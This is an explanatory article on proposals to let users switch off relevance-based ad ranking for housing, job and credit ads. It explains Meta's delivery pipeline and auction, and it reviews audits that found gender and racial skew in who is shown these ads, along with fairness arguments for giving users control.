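# User control over relevance ranking of housing, job and credit ads

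## How a platform decides who sees a housing, job or credit ad

Online platforms rank the available ads for each user, partly by predicting how that person will respond to each one, a process called relevance optimisation. A poor prediction matters more for an ad for a flat, a job or a loan than for an ad for shoes, because someone who never sees the ad may miss the opportunity altogether. US law also prohibits discrimination in housing, employment and credit advertising. US platforms therefore handle these ads under special rules. The term "high-stakes ads" below refers to these three categories, though some writers also include insurance, education and health care.

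*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) suggests letting users turn off relevance predictions for housing, job and credit ads while keeping them for entertainment and product ads. The paper is mainly about a system that Meta built to even out the audiences of housing, job and credit ads, and it raises the idea only in its closing discussion. The researchers object that the platform currently decides what counts as relevant, and infers it from imperfect signals in people's behaviour instead of from their true interests. Relevance predictions enter the process at more than one point, so judging the proposal requires knowing what users would be turning off.

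The advertiser chooses who may see an ad, which is called targeting, and the platform then chooses who among those people does see it, which is called ad delivery. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) based its study of Facebook on this distinction, and most later work keeps it. The platform cannot avoid choosing. For example, an employer who targets every adult in a city and spends $20 a day cannot reach them all.

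### From upload to shortlist

An employer advertising a warehouse job on Facebook uploads a headline, text, an image and a link, and declares that the ad concerns employment. It then describes the audience it wants, sets a budget and chooses a goal, such as clicks on the link. Facebook reviews the ad and then begins delivering it.

According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, a developer guide updated in June 2026, Facebook decides who gets an ad based partly on the result the advertiser chooses, called the "optimization goal". An advertiser who wants app installations reaches people likely to install the app, and an employer who wants clicks reaches people likely to click. Advertisers can also ask for as many showings as possible.

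The eligible audience is everyone who fits an ad's targeting. A 2022 agreement between Meta and the US Department of Justice defines it slightly more narrowly, counting only those who also received at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the previous thirty days, which excludes dormant accounts.

Some advertisers now also let Meta define the audience. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) describes a suite of automated settings and campaign types for which the advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and the ad material. Meta's system then determines who sees which version, where and at what price, so nearly all of the selection happens in delivery rather than in the advertiser's targeting.

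Each time someone opens a Meta app, there is an ad slot to fill, and too many ads are eligible for Meta to run its best models on every one. A faster system first makes a shortlist. When Meta introduced Andromeda, its system for this stage, in December 2024, it said the system narrows tens of millions of ads to a few thousand based on their predicted relevance to the user. Larger models then rank the shortlisted ads.

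Meta announced a new generation of Andromeda at the end of October 2026. *Meta's 2026 Ads Rebuild* (Benini, 2026), by the head of paid social at a marketing agency, reports that the old version searched an index, so an ad could come up only if it was in roughly the right part. According to Meta, the new version skips the index and scores each person's eligible ads one by one, at a rate of over a billion a second. A companion system, GenRecs, generates a description of the ideal ad for the user and compares it with the text and images of real ads, so an ad with no track record can get a prediction on its first day.

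A user can therefore miss the warehouse job ad because the platform left it off the shortlist before any auction. A switch that changed only the auction would not turn off this earlier filter.

### The auction

The shortlisted ads compete in an auction for the slot. Meta generally bids on the advertiser's behalf: the employer sets a budget, and perhaps a cap, and the platform chooses a bid for each user. The employer never learns what those individual bids were. On a help page about its ads, Instagram names three factors that make up an ad's score, and Imana and colleagues give the formula that joins them:

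**Total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score**

The ad with the highest total value, which combines the advertiser's bid, an estimated action rate and a quality score, wins. The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this user takes the action the advertiser wants. The quality score reflects factors such as how often people hide the ad and whether it relies on sensational language. Multiplying the bid by the action rate gives the average value of one showing to the advertiser, so the highest bid can lose if its action rate is low. For example, if a click is worth $5 and one in fifty viewers clicks, a showing is worth ten cents.

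Instagram describes the bid as the advertiser's own. This is only partly true under automatic bidding, where the employer's budget limits the bid but does not set it. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta's machine learning controls all three terms of the formula and that the advertiser can see none of them.

Relevance enters the auction through the estimated action rate, and Meta has repeatedly rebuilt the models that estimate it since 2025. In November 2025, the company described GEM, a very large model trained on how people interact with ads and ordinary posts (Meta, 2025). Its inputs include a person's activity history and attributes such as age and location. Running GEM each time someone opens an app would take too much computation, so Meta transfers what it has learned to smaller models that can respond in time. In October 2026, *Meta's Generative Ads Model (GEM)* (Li, Liu and colleagues,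 2026) reported that a single central model now predicts clicks and conversions (purchases, sign-ups and the like) across all of Meta's apps, replacing the separate prediction systems that each part of each app used to have.

In an August post on its engineering blog, Meta (2026) described a model that processes thousands of a user's earlier clicks, views and purchases ahead of time and stores a compact summary. A second model combines this summary with each candidate ad when it ranks them. An earlier post from Meta (2026), in March, described a ranking model with on the order of a trillion parameters, which has chosen ads on Instagram since late 2025 and takes about a tenth of a second. The prediction for a warehouse job ad can therefore draw on a long record of behaviour, most of which may be unrelated to looking for work. Meta judges these models by results for advertisers, and credited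 the Instagram model with a 5% rise in the rate at which targeted users click on ads.

For example, suppose Meta bids $5 per click for the job ad, which has a quality score of 0.01. The models predict a 2% chance that user A will click and a 1% chance that user B will. The only serious rival is a product ad with a total value of 0.08 for either user.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted click rate for the job ad | 2% | 1% |
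| Total value of the job ad | 5 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 5 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06 |
| Total value of the product ad | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Ad the user sees | Job | Product |

The employer targeted both people, but only A sees the job ad. The cutoff is a predicted click rate of 1.4%, at which the job ad is worth exactly 0.08. A user at 1.5% sees the job ad and a user at 1.3% sees the product ad, so a slight difference in prediction can determine which ad a user sees. To reach B, whose predicted rate is 1%, the employer would have to bid more than $7.

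B may have a good job and not want to leave it, in which case the ad would have been useless to B. Or perhaps B would have wanted the job, but the models scored B low because people with a similar history seldom click on such ads. The auction has the same result in both cases. Much of the disagreement over the switch is about how often the second case occurs and who is harmed when it does.

B can also miss the job ad because another advertiser bids more for B's attention. If the platform predicts the same 2% response rate for B as for A, but a retailer bids enough to raise the product ad's value to 0.12, the job ad still loses at 0.11. Ali and colleagues call this a market effect. Some people are worth more to advertisers than others, and an advertiser with a low budget tends not to reach them. If those people belong disproportionately to one sex or race, the job ad's audience will tilt away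 from that group even if the platform predicts the same response from everyone. Turning off relevance optimisation for job ads would not remove that tilt.

Real auctions are more complicated than the table shows. Ali and colleagues note that platforms spread an advertiser's budget over the campaign and sometimes skip an advertiser whose ad the same user has just seen, but they found the exact rules poorly documented. Instagram says it may also make adjustments that affect outcomes and prices. One of these is Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS), which raises or lowers bids on high-stakes ads so that the people who see an ad are closer in sex and estimated race to the people eligible to see it.

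### Impressions, reach and skew

The platform counts one impression each time the winning ad appears on a screen, including repeat showings to the same person. Reach is the number of different people who saw the ad, or strictly the number of different accounts. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Its impressions are split equally between the sexes, but it reached 100 men and only one woman. Repeat showings may be worth paying for when the ad is for a product, but reach is usually more informative for a job ad, because the woman learns nothing new about the vacancy from the hundredth showing.

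Skew is a difference in make-up between the audience an ad reaches and the audience eligible to see it. In the warehouse job example, 1,000 people might be eligible, half of them men. The predicted click rate exceeds 1.4% for 300 of the men and 100 of the women, and every auction has the same rival at 0.08. The ad reaches those 400 people, 75% of whom are men, compared with 50% of those eligible, so the skew is 25 percentage points. The employer did not ask for this skew, and the models can produce it without data on anyone's sex if men and women on the platform have tended to click on different things. Audits with real ads have found this kind of skew on Facebook.

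Measuring skew against the eligible audience separates the effects of delivery from the advertiser's choices. If the employer had uploaded a contact list that was 80% male and the ad had reached an audience that was 80% male, the skew would be zero because the imbalance would come from the targeting. This measure does not separate the effects of the platform's predictions from market effects.

### What the special rules restrict

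Meta's rules for high-stakes ads depend on a label, the special ad category, which advertisers use to declare that an ad offers housing, employment or credit. Meta also examines ads for these subjects itself and refuses to run one that lacks the label. It seems to check only for missing labels, since it ran ads for a hair product and for golf that Imana and colleagues had declared as housing ads for their experiments. The same researchers noted that Meta planned to add insurance and financial products to the covered subjects from January 2025. A user switch for high-stakes ads would presumably rely on this label, so it would not affect high-stakes ads that lack it.

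The label's restrictions began as a response to abuses of targeting. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, showed that they could run housing ads on Facebook that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities". Two years later the National Fair Housing Alliance, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Communications Workers of America and others sued the company, and they settled in March 2019. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sandberg, announced the changes in *Doing More to Protect Against Discrimination in Housing, Employment and Credit Advertising*. Advertisers in the three categories could no longer target by age, gender or ZIP code. They would have far fewer other targeting options, none of which would describe a protected class or appear to relate to one. Facebook also promised a tool that would let anyone search its current US housing ads.

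Google followed in June 2020. Spencer (2020) wrote in *Upcoming update to housing, employment, and credit advertising policies* that advertisers in the same three categories would no longer be able to target or exclude people by gender, age, parental status, marital status or ZIP code. Google already barred targeting by race, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, national origin and disability. It had worked on the change with the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and planned to apply it in the United States and Canada by the end of that year.

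Both sets of rules limit what an advertiser may specify. Neither announcement mentions any change to how the platform chooses among the people who remain eligible. The employer in the example targeted A and B alike, so it could comply with all of these rules and B would still see the product ad. Wider targeting can even give the predictions more influence over who sees an ad. With a budget that reaches 400 people, the platform must pass over 600 people in an eligible audience of 1,000 and 9,600 in an audience of 10,000.

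Employers have been unable to target job ads by age on Facebook since the settlement, but in a 2025 engineering post Meta listed age among the user attributes that GEM learns from and described no exception for job ads. The post may not cover everything, and Meta may well handle job ads separately at some stage, but the changes Sandberg announced would not require it to.

When HUD sued Facebook in 2019 over discrimination in its advertising, the company replied that the agency had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery systems played a part. Meta did not commit to changing delivery itself until its 2022 agreement with the Department of Justice, which led to the VRS.

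## Evidence that relevance predictions skew these ads

When HUD sued Facebook in 2019, researchers already suspected that the platform's delivery system skewed job and housing ads. They had no test that could separate the platform's effect from the effects of advertisers, rival bidders and users, but they have since built one. Its results matter for the switch because turning off relevance predictions can remove only the skew they cause.

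*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026), a study of a US state agency's ads on Google, lists three main causes of skew. First, the platform's models can predict lower relevance scores for one group, possibly because of stereotypes in the data they learned from. Second, higher-bidding advertisers compete for the same users, and the switch would not remove the skew this causes. Third, groups may differ in baseline engagement, which is how often their members would actually respond to the ad.

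The switch would remove skew from real differences in baseline engagement as well as skew from mistaken predictions, because both enter the auction through the estimated action rate. People may judge the two cases differently, though, because when baseline engagement differs, the platform's predictions about the people who miss the ad are right on average.

### The paired-ad method

Ali and colleagues introduced the method that most later audits use. The auditor runs two ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and changes only the content. If more men than women are online, or a retailer is bidding heavily for women, this affects both ads equally. So a difference between the two audiences that is too large to be chance must come from how the platform treats the content.

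The auditor compares the two audiences with each other rather than with an even split. Some housing ads that Ali and colleagues ran in North Carolina show why. The researchers tried to target an audience that was half Black and half white, yet an unrelated ad that linked to Google reached an audience that was roughly 72% Black. Perhaps the Black voters on their list were more likely to use Facebook, or other advertisers bid less to reach them. Someone who looked only at a housing ad with a 72% Black audience might have blamed the platform's predictions for a skew that the Google ad also had.

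The usual test takes the share of one group, such as women, among the people each ad reached (s₁ and s₂) and divides the gap by its standard error:

**Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]**

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people the two ads reached, and s is the group's share of the combined audience. If each ad reaches 1,500 people and the shares are near one half, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of four percentage points.

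Facebook tells advertisers the sex, age and location of the people an ad reached, but not their race. Ali and colleagues inferred race using North Carolina's voter records, which list it. They built an audience of white voters from one set of the state's media markets and Black voters from another, so that a viewer's location indicated their race. They ran each housing ad a second time with the two groups' areas swapped, in case tastes in housing differed between the areas. About 10% of the ads' audience was outside the chosen areas, and the researchers could not assign those people a race.

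### How Facebook responded to an ad's content

Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads, beginning with ads for products. The audience for a bodybuilding ad was more than 75% male, and the audience for a cosmetics ad was more than 90% female. When the researchers removed the text and images, so that only the links differed, the audiences were 48% and 40% male. Restoring the text changed little, but restoring the images brought back the large gap. In another run, they swapped the two ads' images after six and a half hours. Within an hour, the gender makeup of the two audiences had reversed, with no significant change in how often men or women clicked.

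That speed suggested that Facebook was judging the images itself and not waiting to see how people reacted. To check, the researchers made 98% transparent copies of five pictures of stereotypical interest to men and five of stereotypical interest to women. The copies looked like blank white squares to people, but software could still read the pictures. Ads with the transparent "male" pictures reached an audience that was just over 43% male, compared with 39% for the "female" ones. When the researchers targeted all US adults, the figures were 58% and 44%. They found no statistically significant difference between the audiences of the transparent ads and those of the visible versions.

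The white squares all looked the same to viewers, so viewers' responses cannot explain the gap. This is the most direct evidence that automated predictions produce skew by themselves. However, the pictures did not advertise jobs or housing, and the gaps were much smaller than the gap between the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads.

For jobs, the researchers ran ads for eleven occupations for 24 hours, targeted the same audience with each, and asked Facebook to optimize for clicks. Each occupation had five versions of its ad, four showing a person (a Black or white man or woman) and one showing nobody. In the most extreme cases, the people who saw ads for lumber jobs were 90% male and 72% white, those who saw ads for supermarket cashiers were 85% female, and those who saw ads for taxi drivers were 75% Black. The researchers compared every pair of occupations, and most of the 55 comparisons remained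 statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Audiences for the housing ads varied less. The audience for luxury rental ads was an estimated 73% Black, compared with 51% for ads for cheap houses for sale, and the researchers found little skew by sex. They cautioned that their results might not hold for other ads for lumberjacks or flats.

Tests in Europe soon found the same pattern. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination*, published in 2020, reported that an ad for truck drivers had reached 4,864 men and 386 women. In 2021 the campaign group Global Witness posted real vacancies on Facebook in the UK without targeting either sex. Men made up 96% of the people who saw the ad for mechanics and 75% for pilots, while women made up 95% for nursery nurses and 77% for psychologists. Facebook replied that its system tries to show people the ads that will interest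 them most.

Global Witness then tested job ads in six countries, including France and the Netherlands. According to its report *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023), the group asked only that the ads reach adults who lived in a country or had recently been there, and it chose a goal that directs ads to the people most likely to click. Prakken d'Oliveira, a law firm that represented the group, reports that ads for receptionists went to women 97% of the time and ads for mechanics went to men 96% of the time. Across all six countries, men were 90.9% of the audience for mechanic ads and women were 78.6% of the audience for preschool teacher ads, according to Ekklesia, a British news and comment site. The law firm's complaint on behalf of Global Witness led the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights to find indirect sex discrimination.

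The pattern varied by country. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, quoting CNN, notes that women were only 39% of the people who saw an ad for psychologists in India, and that an ad for pilots had a more balanced audience in South Africa. This would fit a system that learns from local behaviour, but a handful of ads is too few to establish that.

Global Witness ran its French and Dutch ads in two-day periods spread over several weeks, so competition from other advertisers may have varied from one ad to the next. But it would have had to vary enormously to explain why one ad's audience was 97% women and another's was 96% men. A more serious objection applies to all of these job tests, including the one by Ali and colleagues. Most mechanics are men, for example, so a platform could say that it showed the mechanic ad to people who were qualified for the work or wanted it, and that more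 of them were men.

### Jobs with the same requirements

*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) addresses the part of this objection that concerns qualifications. US employment law lets an employer prefer people with the qualifications a job requires, so a platform might defend a skewed audience on those grounds. The researchers therefore paired vacancies with similar requirements from employers, or branches of retail, that had very different proportions of men and women.

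| Job | Employer or trade with more men | Employer or trade with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (more than half of drivers are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women hold 17.9% of sales jobs at car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (women hold 62% of sales jobs in jewellery shops) |

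Anyone qualified to deliver pizzas is about as well qualified to deliver groceries. If a platform selected people by qualification, the Domino's and Instacart ads would reach similar proportions of women. If its models had learned who usually deals with each company, the Instacart ad would reach proportionally more women. An auditor can therefore tell the two explanations apart without knowing anyone's qualifications.

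The researchers ran the ads on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021 with a budget of $50 each. They kept the wording neutral and used company logos or pictures of offices. They tested each of the three jobs on three audiences. All nine tests on Facebook showed a significant skew in the same direction as the existing workforce's. Differences in qualification cannot easily explain this.

On LinkedIn, eight of the nine tests showed no significant skew, and the ninth was barely significant. LinkedIn does not report the sex of an ad's audience, so the researchers inferred it from location, which LinkedIn withheld for 31% to 43% of the people reached. Some samples were also small, so the LinkedIn tests were weaker and could have missed a modest skew. Still, LinkedIn also scores ads by predicted engagement, so the contrast suggests that relevance ranking need not produce skew as large as Facebook's.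 How a platform builds and trains its models probably matters too.

In these tests, Imana and colleagues asked both platforms to look for people likely to act, for example by applying. They repeated the Facebook tests with the goal set to reach, meaning that Facebook should show an ad to as many people as possible. The gap between the sexes narrowed for all three jobs, but at least two of the three tests for each job still showed a significant skew. They concluded that Facebook was responsible for the remaining skew, since the advertiser had not asked for clicks or applications.

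A switch that only changed the advertiser's goal to reach would probably leave part of the skew in place. Employers can already choose that goal, and Facebook still treated the paired ads differently under it. Ali and colleagues also used it for their transparent pictures and found skew. The content of an ad evidently influenced delivery by some route other than the advertiser's request for clicks, perhaps through the quality score or the shortlist.

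### Skew by race

In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) applied the idea of matched opportunities to race. In the United States, Black students make up 25% of enrolment at for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. The researchers paired each of three for-profit colleges with a public one. All offered online degrees, and most admitted the majority of applicants. Between April 2023 and April 2024, they ran each pair of ads on Meta to audiences of 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters in North Carolina, using the location method to work out who had seen them.

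When the ads used neutral pictures of a campus or logo, the for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users than the public college's in all six tests, and the difference was significant in five. The skew grew when the researchers used pictures from the colleges' own ads, in which for-profit colleges had more often shown Black faces and public colleges white ones. In one pair, the skew rose from 7 percentage points to 11. A college that picks such a picture may not realise how much the platform will add to its effect.

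A third set of tests used ads for DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, three universities whose marketing or recruitment had drawn legal scrutiny. All three ads reached proportionally more Black users than the public college's ad did, and two of the differences were significant. The audience for DeVry's ad was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's. The possible harm here comes from seeing an ad rather than missing it, because for-profit colleges tend to leave students with more trouble with debt and lower earnings than comparable students have elsewhere.

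Meta began applying the VRS to US housing ads in January 2023 and extended it to job and credit ads later that year. Education ads fall outside Meta's special ad category, so the VRS did not adjust them. The college ads therefore let auditors see how Meta's delivery treated race in 2023 and 2024 without that correction. A switch limited to housing, employment and credit ads would not cover education ads either.

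Only a few US states publish voters' race, which limits where anyone can run such an audit. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) examines what happens when auditors estimate race from surnames and addresses instead. The researchers applied a standard method to 100,000 North Carolina voters and accepted any label with a probability above 50%. They found that 47% of the people labelled Black were white, and 14% of those labelled white were Black.

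Mistakes of this kind hide skew. Suppose one ad reaches 10% of both Black and white users, while the ad paired with it reaches 8.7% of Black users and 11.3% of white users. If the target audience is evenly split, the second ad's viewers are 43.5% Black, a skew of 6.5 points. With the error rates above, and leaving other races aside, the group labeled "Black" is nearly half white, and the second ad reaches 9.9% of it, compared with 10.9% of the group labeled "white". The auditor would measure a skew of only 2.4 points and might well attribute it to chance.

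Imana and colleagues proved, under assumptions that include skew following people's true race, that errors in inferring race make a real skew look smaller and do not create one where none exists. In an audit that relies on inferred race, a finding of skew is therefore more trustworthy than a finding of no skew. They also developed a correction for these errors, but have tried it only on simulated ads. In simulations where each ad reached about 650 people, the uncorrected test missed cases in which Black users received an ad at between 74% and 92% of the normal rate, and the corrected test detected them.

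### When women cost more to reach

The clearest evidence that competition skews delivery comes from an ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran it on Facebook in 191 countries and targeted men and women equally. Men received about 2.5 million impressions and women about 2 million. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, where men received 45% more than women.

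Women clicked on such ads more often than men did, on 0.167% of impressions compared with 0.131%, which suggests that Facebook had not learned that women ignore them. Women also used Facebook at least as much as men. The gap in how often men and women were shown the ads was no smaller in countries where more women worked or went to school. That check is fairly weak, because the researchers lacked figures for many countries and grouped those with the countries that scored low.

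The researchers found that advertisers pay more to reach women, especially at the ages where women had missed the STEM ad most. Women control much household spending, and data from an online retailer showed that women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men to buy something. Shops would therefore outbid a careers website with a low bid in many auctions to show ads to women. According to Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, the researchers also ran the ad on Instagram, Twitter and Google's ad network, and men received more impressions there too.

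Lambrecht and Tucker ran a single ad rather than a matched pair, so they could not rule out that Facebook's models also rated it less relevant to women. Women's higher click rate is evidence against that explanation but does not disprove it, because it covers only the women Facebook chose to show the ad to. If Facebook showed the ad to the women most likely to click and to a broader range of men, women would have the higher click rate even if both sexes were equally interested.

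Ali and colleagues tested the competition hypothesis more directly by varying only an ad's daily budget, from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% male at the lowest budgets and under 45% male at the highest. Because the ad's content stayed the same, different predictions about it cannot explain this shift.

### When groups respond differently

If women are less likely than men to click on an ad for a warehouse job, a model that predicted every individual's response perfectly would still show the ad to more men, and the auction could turn a small difference in click rates into a large difference in who sees the ad. Suppose men's click rates average 1.5% and women's 1.3%, both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, and anyone above 1.4% sees the ad. About 69% of the men and 31% of the women would see it. If the eligible audience is half men and half women,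 about 69% of the people who see the ad would be men, although men are only about 15% more likely to click on average.

No audit described so far rules out real differences in interest as a cause of the skew in job ads. Imana and colleagues controlled for qualifications in 2021, but people with the same qualifications can have different interests. Women may know Instacart better than Domino's, or may prefer an employer where other women work. The 2024 college audit similarly lists familiarity with a college's name as a possible confounder. The narrower gaps under the reach goal fit a real difference in response and a mistaken prediction of one equally well.

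Two results suggest that baseline engagement does not fully explain the skew. The transparent pictures produced skew even though viewers could see no difference between them. The STEM ad reached fewer women, although women who saw it were more likely than men to click. Neither result shows that Facebook's predictions were inaccurate for ordinary job ads. The models may have learned to link certain images with men because men had clicked on similar images before.

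Past clicks are also a poor guide to women's interest in, say, lumber jobs if the platform has rarely shown them ads for such jobs. A woman who has never seen one of these ads has had no chance to click on one, and a low prediction then makes the platform less likely to show her one. It is hard for outside auditors to tell how much of a measured difference in engagement arises this way, because they would need to know which ads each person had already been shown.

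### What outside audits cannot see

An auditor who buys ads receives totals, such as the number of women an ad reached in a given county, but cannot see the score Meta gave each person or the list of people it dropped before the auction. Someone with access to those records could check whether women and men equally likely to apply for a job received equal scores. That is close to what someone deciding whether to turn the scores off would want to know, and no paired-ad audit can measure it. The audits are also expensive for what they cover. The 2021 study cost nearly $5,000 in ads for three kinds of job.

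The relative sizes of the causes depend on the ad. The share of women in the audience differed by about 75 percentage points between Ali and colleagues' lumber and cashier ads, far more than the ten or so points that budget accounted for. Between ads for two similar colleges, the gap in the audience's racial make-up was 7 to 11 points, about as large as the budget effect on sex.

The causes also don't simply add up, because the auction multiplies a bid by a prediction. In the earlier warehouse example, user B misses the job ad because its total value of 0.06 is lower than a product ad's 0.08. If the product ad's value were only 0.05, both users would see the job ad, even though B's predicted click rate would still be half of A's. Relevance predictions may therefore do the most damage to groups whose attention other advertisers also want.

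The percentages above describe delivery systems from 2024 or earlier, and Meta has rebuilt its main ranking models since then. Later work mostly concerns remedies. Imana and colleagues tested the VRS in 2025, and Corpus and Koenecke tried budget splitting after finding that Google had shown a 2024 business-support campaign disproportionately to users it labelled male. Meta's newer models still learn from people's past clicks and process the text and images of ads, so the mechanism that Ali and colleagues identified probably still operates, but the old percentages are a poor guide to how much skew it produces now.

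## The case for letting users switch relevance off

In June 2025, Imana and colleagues described letting users switch off relevance optimisation as only "one possible solution", and suggested that regulators might usefully require approaches that give users more say. They did not build the switch or test it with users, and they did not say how a platform should choose among high-stakes ads once a user has turned relevance optimisation off.

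Upturn, a US non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, turned the paper into a guide for lawyers and enforcement agencies that same June. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) lists minimum standards for a delivery system that does not discriminate. One is that platforms should ask users what they want from ads for economic opportunities and act on the answers, instead of relying on their own judgement of relevance. The standards apply to insurance, education and health care as well as to housing, jobs and credit.

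The switch lets users reject the platform's predictions, whereas Upturn's standard requires the platform to collect information about what users would like to see. A platform could adopt either one without the other.

"Allowing users to turn off" relevance most naturally means that it is on by default. A regulator could instead choose one of two stricter rules.

| Version | A user who never opens the settings | A user who wants ranked job ads |
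|---|---|---|
| On unless the user turns it off | Gets ranked ads | Gets them |
| Off unless the user turns it on | Gets unranked ads | Can have them |
| Off for everyone | Gets unranked ads | Cannot have them |

The first two versions give everyone the same options and differ only for people who leave the setting alone, which is most users if few people change settings.

### Clicks as evidence of what people want

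Platforms train relevance models on what people do, which makes sense if people generally do what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) question that assumption in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, using the example of a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest empties the bowl and the well-meaning host refills it, although the guest may have been hoping someone would take it away. The researchers likewise assume that the platform only wants to make its users happy, so the problem they describe can occur without greed.

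In their model, a user views a series of posts or videos. An impulsive part of the user, "system 1", reacts to whatever is on the screen, while a thoughtful part, "system 2", thinks ahead. The researchers treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones. Each item is worth v to system 2 on average and costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, there is a probability q that system 2 still wants more. Once system 2 has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but each item has a probability p of tempting system 1 into viewing the next one. For a user who visits at all, the averages are:

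**Net benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)**

**Items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)**

The first term in each formula covers the items that system 2 wanted. The second covers the items viewed on impulse, which make the visit longer but leave the user worse off. For example, let W be 1 and v be 1.6, and suppose the platform tries two changes to its feed:

| | Original feed | More tempting items | Items that hold interest longer |
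|---|---|---|---|
| p (temptation) | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| q (lasting interest) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| Items viewed | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Net benefit | 3 | 0 | 4.8 |

Both changes lengthen the average visit from five items to eight. A platform that records only the length of visits cannot tell them apart, even though one makes the user better off and the other removes the whole benefit of visiting. If p rose any further, the user would be better off staying away and, in the model, would suddenly quit.

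The model is about feeds and applies only loosely to ads, since few people click on job ads compulsively. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that engagement is a good guide to what users want when no item is very tempting and all items are worth about the same. Job ads alone may come close to meeting the first condition. But they share a screen with ads for games and trainers, and someone scrolling at night may click on those and skip a job ad they would have been glad to see on Monday morning. A ranking model trained on those clicks would predict that this person has little interest in job ads.

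The second condition is harder to defend because a job or a flat can matter far more to a person than any advertised product.

### The cost of a missed ad

Suppose a warehouse job ad has a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting someone a job worth $4,000 more to them than their present one. Seeing the ad is then worth $2 to them on average. If an ad for trainers has a 1 in 50 chance of leading to a purchase that leaves them $5 better off, seeing it is worth 10 cents. With these invented figures, the job ad would be the better use of the slot even if its chance of success were only 1 in 30,000.

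The auction does not make this comparison, because the bid reflects what a click is worth to the advertiser, not to the user. An employer with plenty of applicants may bid very little for a click that could change an applicant's life. Someone who is happy at work may gain nothing from the ad, so the argument is strongest for people who are looking for a job or would switch to a better one.

A user who sees a useless ad can hide it, which gives the platform some evidence of its error. The platform gets no such feedback when it fails to show someone a relevant job ad, because that person can't hide or complain about an ad they never saw.

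*Increasing Fairness in Targeted Advertising* (Eren, Hondrich and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two friends of similar background who want to work in tech. One finds a job through a social media ad, while the other never sees such an ad, probably because of their gender. Many countries' laws would in principle let the second friend sue. But the friend would have to prove discrimination from ads they were never shown, which the introduction to these guidelines calls "a seemingly impossible feat".

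The mildest version of the switch is a setting that users have to find for themselves. People who do not know they are missing job ads have little reason to look for it, so the argument supports having relevance off by default. Some contributors to the guidelines suggested a repository where users could find out which job ads they might be missing, which would help people who already suspect a problem.

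### When a difference in ads is fair

If user B has a good job and would rather see an ad for trainers, it is hard to say that showing the warehouse job only to user A wrongs B. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) turned this intuition into a formal definition. Korolova later proposed the switch with three other researchers.

They start from individual fairness, an existing rule under which people who are similar for the purpose at hand should get similar outcomes. Let π(i) be the probabilities with which person i gets each possible outcome, such as a 70% chance of the job ad and a 30% chance of the product ad. D measures the distance between two such sets of probabilities, and d(i, j) measures how different persons i and j are for the task, such as in their qualifications. Both run from 0 to 1. The rule requires, for every pair of people:

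**D(π(i), π(j)) ≤ d(i, j)**

Two equally qualified people are at distance 0, so they must have exactly the same chance of seeing the job ad, whatever they want.

Economists who study fair division use a different rule, envy-freeness, which ignores qualifications. It requires that nobody prefer another person's outcome to their own:

**π(i) ⪰ᵢ π(j)**

The symbol ⪰ᵢ means "person i likes this at least as much as".

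Preference-informed individual fairness combines the two. For every i and j, there must be some alternative outcome p for person i such that:

**D(p, π(j)) ≤ d(i, j) and π(i) ⪰ᵢ p**

Here p is an outcome that would have treated i fairly in comparison with j, and i likes their actual outcome at least as much as p. The rule therefore allows the outcomes of i and j to differ more than their qualifications justify, as long as i prefers what they got.

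Suppose the warehouse job requires a forklift licence, which A and B have and C lacks. The distance between A and B is 0, and the distance from either of them to C is 1. A and C both want to see the job ad. The platform shows it to A and shows the product ad to B and C.

| Rule | If B prefers the product ad | If B prefers the job ad |
|---|---|---|
| Individual fairness | Broken: A and B are equally qualified but see different ads | Broken for the same reason |
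| Envy-freeness | Broken: C envies A | Broken: B and C envy A |
| Preference-informed fairness | Met | Broken: B would rather have had A's ad |

Individual fairness rules out the outcome even when everyone with a licence is content with it. Envy-freeness rules it out because of C's envy, even though C cannot do the job. Only the combined rule depends on what B wants, which the platform does not know.

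Kim and colleagues note that ad platforms often say their targeting follows users' interests. Under this definition, that would be a good defence if it were true, but the definition assumes that people's preferences are known. The researchers identify this as their most demanding technical assumption, and add that a platform might estimate a minority's preferences less accurately than the majority's. Estimates based on clicks have a further problem, because people may click on things they wouldn't choose on reflection. A person's own choice is better evidence of what they want, which is the main reason to involve users.

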